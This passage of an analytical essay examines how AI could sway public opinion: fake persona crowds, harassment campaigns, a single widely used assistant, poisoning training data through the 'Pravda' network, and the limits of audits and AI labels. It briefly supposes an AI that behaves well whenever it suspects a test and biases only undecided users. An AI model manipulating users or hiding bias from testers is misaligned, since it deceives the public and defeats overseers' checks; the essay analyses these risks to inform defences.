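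Ten thousand identities would make up 0.02% of the national platform, too few to look like a movement. An operator could instead split them into crowds of 17 and reach the 25% level in 588 groups of 50 real members each. Those 29,400 people are still a tiny share of the country, but the operator can choose them. They might belong to local branches of a political party or maintain widely used software. If each identity joined ten groups, the operator would reach 294,000 people, though investigators would then have more links to follow.

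The calculation assumes that everyone reads everything on a platform, which nobody does. If most readers of a popular post see only the first 20 comments, five false ones among those 20 make up a quarter of what they see. The operator must then get those five to the top, and the experiment with false votes suggests that early support helps. This gives platforms another reason to ignore votes from suspicious accounts, as Reddit already tries to do.

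Very large numbers of AI identities could also reduce the influence each one adds. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI posts flood a platform, readers and ranking software may rely more on signs of status, such as follower counts, verification badges and fame. New personas would then have less influence, but so would ordinary people who lack those signs.

Large numbers of fake accounts can still do harm when the aim isn't persuasion. Schroeder and colleagues describe how thousands of AI personas could abuse a politician, journalist or academic until that person withdraws from public life. The target may suspect that the accounts are fake and still be unable to read anything else. Each extra identity keeps adding pressure, because the operator wants to exhaust one person and many accounts are harder to block than one.

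### One assistant with a billion users

A chatbot such as ChatGPT needs no false identities to reach many people, because many instances of it can talk to different users at once under one name. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If an assistant with that many users changed the mind of one in 10,000 on a question, it would persuade 120,000 people. An operator with 10,000 false personas would need each persona to persuade 12 people to match that total.

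This route depends on how persuasive a single AI can be. In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and co-authors found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is a demanding test because both groups are experienced at persuasion, and a donation is better evidence of persuasion than a questionnaire answer.

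However, a comparison with human experts doesn't show how many people an AI would persuade in everyday use. If the experts' effect is small, an effect three times as large may still be small. People who join an experiment have also agreed to hear an argument, unlike someone who asks an assistant for a recipe.

Song and colleagues' older experiment probably understates how persuasive a single agent can be. Its single agent persuaded hardly anyone, which seems to contradict the result above, but that agent recited prepared arguments and gave only short, tightly controlled replies to participants. A current model can answer a person's actual objections. The experiment is better evidence about the effect of adding agents when the arguments stay the same.

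An AI assistant can also spread someone else's message without its developer knowing. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, a group of websites that repeat the same articles across hundreds of web addresses. The sites are hard to use and have few human visitors, so they are probably aimed at the software that collects text to train language models. If the articles enter the training data, assistants may repeat their claims to people who have never heard of the sites. Checks on social media accounts don't affect this method because it needs only websites.

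### Open accounts, advertisements and persuaded people

An AI could openly run one popular account. Truth Terminal, an account on X, drew a large following in 2024 and helped make a cryptocurrency popular. Its creator openly presented it as an AI, so its followers knew what they were reading. However, a person approved its posts, so it was only partly independent, and a joke about cryptocurrency is easier to spread than a political programme. One such account would satisfy any rule of one account per person if somebody registered it in their own name.

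Paid advertising also lets one account reach millions of people, but its effects on votes are usually small. Eady and colleagues cite experiments that put the effect of political advertisements at about 0.7 percentage points, an estimate that couldn't be reliably distinguished from zero. If the estimate is right, an advertisement seen by a million voters would change about 7,000 votes. That could decide a close local election but would have little effect on a national one. A larger budget would buy more viewers without requiring extra identities.

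People whom an AI has persuaded can then speak for themselves, and so can those it hires. Suppose each persuaded person persuades *r* others on average, and each of those persuades *r* more. If *r* is less than 1, every person whom the AI persuades directly leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

persuaded people. With an invented value of *r* = 0.5, the 120,000 people in the example above would become 240,000. Real values are hard to measure, because friends tend to share opinions whether or not they influence each other.

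Operations that use false accounts still depend on real people to spread their message. Eady and colleagues found that by election day in 2016, 75% to 80% of their respondents' exposure to foreign influence accounts came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts the respondents followed. The herding on the news site also came from real users. No identity check would stop these people, because each is a real person with one account. It shouldn't stop them either, since sharing opinions they have come to hold is an ordinary part of politics.

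### What owners and labels can correct

The main argument for worrying less about open channels is that people can see and correct them. An assistant's maker can test its answers, retrain it or switch it off. Outsiders can ask it the same political question in a hundred ways and publish the results, which is much easier than finding 10,000 hidden accounts. An advertisement has a buyer and an open account has a name, so critics know whom to answer. These checks don't work on a network of fake accounts until somebody exposes it.

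Much of what an assistant tells people is private, though, so others can't reply to a falsehood as forum members can when a persona posts one. Outside tests would catch an assistant that favoured one party in every answer, but they might miss one that did so only with users it judged to be undecided. They might also miss a bias too small to notice in one conversation, which could still matter across a billion users.

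The maker's ability to correct an assistant also helps only if the maker wants to use it. A company or government could bias its own assistant on purpose, which would make the owner the source of the influence. If the AI is acting without instructions, it has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. The maker can still look for bias in records of real conversations, but someone has to think to check for it.

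Labels that tell people they are dealing with an AI might make them more careful, but the evidence that labels reduce persuasion is mixed. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chatbot's success depended on whether people thought it was human. But in a 2025 experiment by Gallegos and co-authors, about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy, which shifted their views by nearly ten percentage points on average. The shift was about the same, with no significant difference, whether the messages were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled.

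In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), small groups discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes while a bot added arguments that nobody had mentioned. The bot widened the range of arguments even when its name identified it as an AI moderator. This shows that people will take up ideas from a source they know is artificial, though the study didn't test persuasion, since the bot was meant to inform the discussion.

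A likely reason is that an argument can be good whoever makes it. A label should matter more when the reader relies on the speaker's experience, as with the false trauma counsellor in the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit. A message that begins "when I was a soldier" loses most of its persuasive power if it is labelled as written by an AI. The experiment with 1,600 people used messages about public policy, which seldom depend on personal history, so it provides little evidence about messages that do.

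An AI label also doesn't show whether the agents in a crowd are independent of one another. Song and colleagues' participants knew that the three agents were AI, but not how independent they were, and several agreeing agents still moved them more than one did. Lee and Lee propose showing whether agents share memory, tools or sources, and pointing out when they repeat the same evidence. A reader could then treat a hundred agents that work from one source as a single opinion. Honest companies could supply this information for the agents they run, but an operator faking a crowd would withhold it, and the platform would have to find out for itself how the agents were connected.
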